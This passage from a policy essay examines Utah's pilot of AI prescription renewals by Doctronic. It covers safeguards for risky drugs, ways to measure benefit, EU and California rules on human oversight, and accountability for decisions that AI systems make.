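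But many people who renew prescriptions don't consult a full record either. In a busy practice, a doctor covering for a colleague may work through a queue of requests without looking closely at each patient's recent tests. Telehealth doctors often have no earlier records. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill, usually for 30 days, based on what the pharmacy has on file. The memorandum concludes that strictly requiring full records would hold the AI to a standard that several existing ways of renewing a prescription don't meet.

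It also admits that the comparison is imperfect. A pharmacist talks to the patient in person and may remember her, and an emergency doctor can examine her. Full records matter most for long-term illness, which the pilot covers. The memorandum compares how much information is available through each route, not how patients fare, so if hurried doctors make many bad renewals, an AI that matches them will too.

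The office considered requiring either full records or a free video visit. It decided instead that Doctronic should recommend one or the other and record why patients decline. A strict requirement would exclude some of the people the pilot is meant to help, since an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

One of the memorandum's other reasons is weaker. It says that records would add little because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory tests. Yet the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memorandum says kidney tests are relevant. The memorandum also proposes requiring test results for certain blood thinners and for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug.

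Those proposals match the AI's authority to the risk of each drug. The memorandum would remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and the state has since done so. It would also set requirements for certain blood thinners that would not apply to allergy tablets. Before renewing one of these blood thinners, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding (including in the brain), newly started painkillers such as aspirin, and recent or planned invasive procedures. If the patient answered yes to any of these, the AI would have to pass the case to a doctor. The first supply would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor at about 90 days and twice a year after that.

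### Would patients have gone without?

The case for the pilot depends largely on people who would otherwise run out of medicine. The memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. Utah has about 1% of the US population, so its share of that 30% would be about 375 deaths a year. AI renewals could prevent only some of these deaths, because Pavelle's 30% includes people who cannot afford their medicine, and others run out during delays that an emergency refill would cover.

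Primary care seems to be getting harder to access. According to preliminary figures from Utah's Office of Professional Licensure Review (OPLR), the number of full-time primary care doctors per person fell by 14% between 2020 and 2024. But Doctronic's most frequent users may be organised people who would have renewed their prescriptions anyway. The $30 benefit assumed earlier would follow if 10% of users would otherwise have gone without their medication and each gap did $300 of harm. If only 2% would have gone without, the benefit falls to $6, plus the value of any time the other users save. At $6, the state would need about 25,000 renewals without a serious injury instead of 5,000.

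Utah promised to track adherence, access, safety and cost when it announced the pilot in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). About three months in, the state had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Counting fast renewals or satisfied customers won't show how many gaps in medication the AI prevented, so the state needs to know what happens to similar people who are not offered it.

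A regulator could test whether the AI prevents gaps in patients' medicine by running a randomised trial of invitations. Suppose a health system identifies 10,000 patients whose prescriptions are about to run out and invites a random half to use the AI. Pharmacy records later show that 20% of the uninvited patients had a gap of at least 30 days in their medicine, compared with 17% of the invited ones. If 30% of the invited patients used the AI because of the invitation, the AI prevented a gap for about one in ten of them (3 percentage points divided by 30%). This assumes that the invitation made no difference to people who ignored it.

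The trial should also count hospital visits, injuries and check-ups, because a gap can be harmless, or even help someone who should have stopped the drug. Doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients in for a visit, according to Stanford Law School's summary of an article by the health law scholar Michelle Mello. If the AI prevents 100 gaps but 200 people miss a blood pressure check, the state needs to know both numbers.

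### Where the pilot stands

Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in Phase 1. In July the company had said it expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. By 9 October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed four pilots, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reported that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. The state's slides mention about 40 more proposals. Doctronic's original 12-month term ended in late October, though the contract allows one extension of up to a year.

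Utah has added companies faster than it has given the first one more authority. Mello warns in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that people often approve one use of AI and soon find they have allowed far more than they intended. The contract lets the state end Doctronic's pilot at any time and for any reason, but doing so may become harder once clinics have reassigned the staff who used to handle renewals.

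### Rules that fix the human role

Other governments have written the human role into law instead of letting it shrink as evidence comes in. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. In most cases the article does not require a person to approve each decision.

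These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, is narrower and stricter. A health insurer may not let AI refuse, delay or change a patient's care on the grounds that the care is medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. Medicare's pilot has a similar rule for denials.

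In clinical matters, Utah's prescribing AI can likewise approve a request but must leave refusals to a doctor. That safeguard suits insurance better than prescriptions, because the main harm from an insurer's AI wrongly approving an injection is usually financial, while a patient wrongly approved for a blood thinner may bleed to death. Utah therefore also has to check approvals.

### Who answers for the decision?

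A rule that keeps a person in charge might be justified even if the AI were more accurate than the person. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as answers. Two doctors, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, developed this argument in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026, and UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises it.

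Parsons and Rodman accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some diagnoses. But they argue that there is often no single correct treatment, because choosing one means deciding which risks a particular patient should take. For example, an 85-year-old who takes a blood thinner to prevent a stroke may start to fall. The drug makes a stroke less likely but a fall more dangerous, and she may fear one far more than the other. Trials often exclude people like her. A good doctor may depart from the guidelines for her sake, and Parsons and Rodman say that "someone must answer for that deviation". They think a doctor who must answer for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose.

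People may also want a hearing, because even an accurate refusal can feel arbitrary if nobody has listened. A patient whose insurer refuses an operation may want to tell someone who can change the decision about something the form didn't cover. European data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions.

Human review protects nobody if the reviewer cannot judge the case. In 2023 ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that the insurer's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. If the report was right, a person formally made every decision, but nobody considered the patients' circumstances or listened to them.

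Parsons and Rodman's own standard rules this out, because they say a clinician really owns a decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in the outcome. Utah's contract doesn't meet that standard for some of its doctors. It protects a doctor from discipline for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, as long as she relies on the AI and does not deal with the patient directly. The named prescriber then has not made the decision, and the licensing division will not punish her for it.

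The company could answer for the decision instead. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. But the May memorandum found that its terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state proposed removing the denial and lifting the cap for renewals. A company that has to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them, and it can correct a fault for every patient at once. But it may treat compensation as a business expense, and it lacks the relationship a doctor may have built with a patient over 20 years.

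The kind of accountability Parsons and Rodman describe therefore seems worthwhile when a decision depends on what the patient values, such as whether to start or stop a risky treatment. It is much less valuable for renewing a prescription for a blood pressure tablet she has taken for ten years without trouble. Utah also lets any patient ask for a doctor, so she can be heard without a doctor reviewing every case.

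If a law requires a reviewer, a regulator can test whether she makes a difference by mixing renewals known to be unsuitable into her ordinary work. Suppose 3% of the AI's renewals are unsuitable, each does $500 of harm, and a check costs $12.50. A reviewer who catches 90% of the unsuitable renewals prevents $13.50 of harm per check on average, slightly more than the check costs. One who catches 10% prevents only $1.50, so patients would be better off if the state spent her salary on something else.
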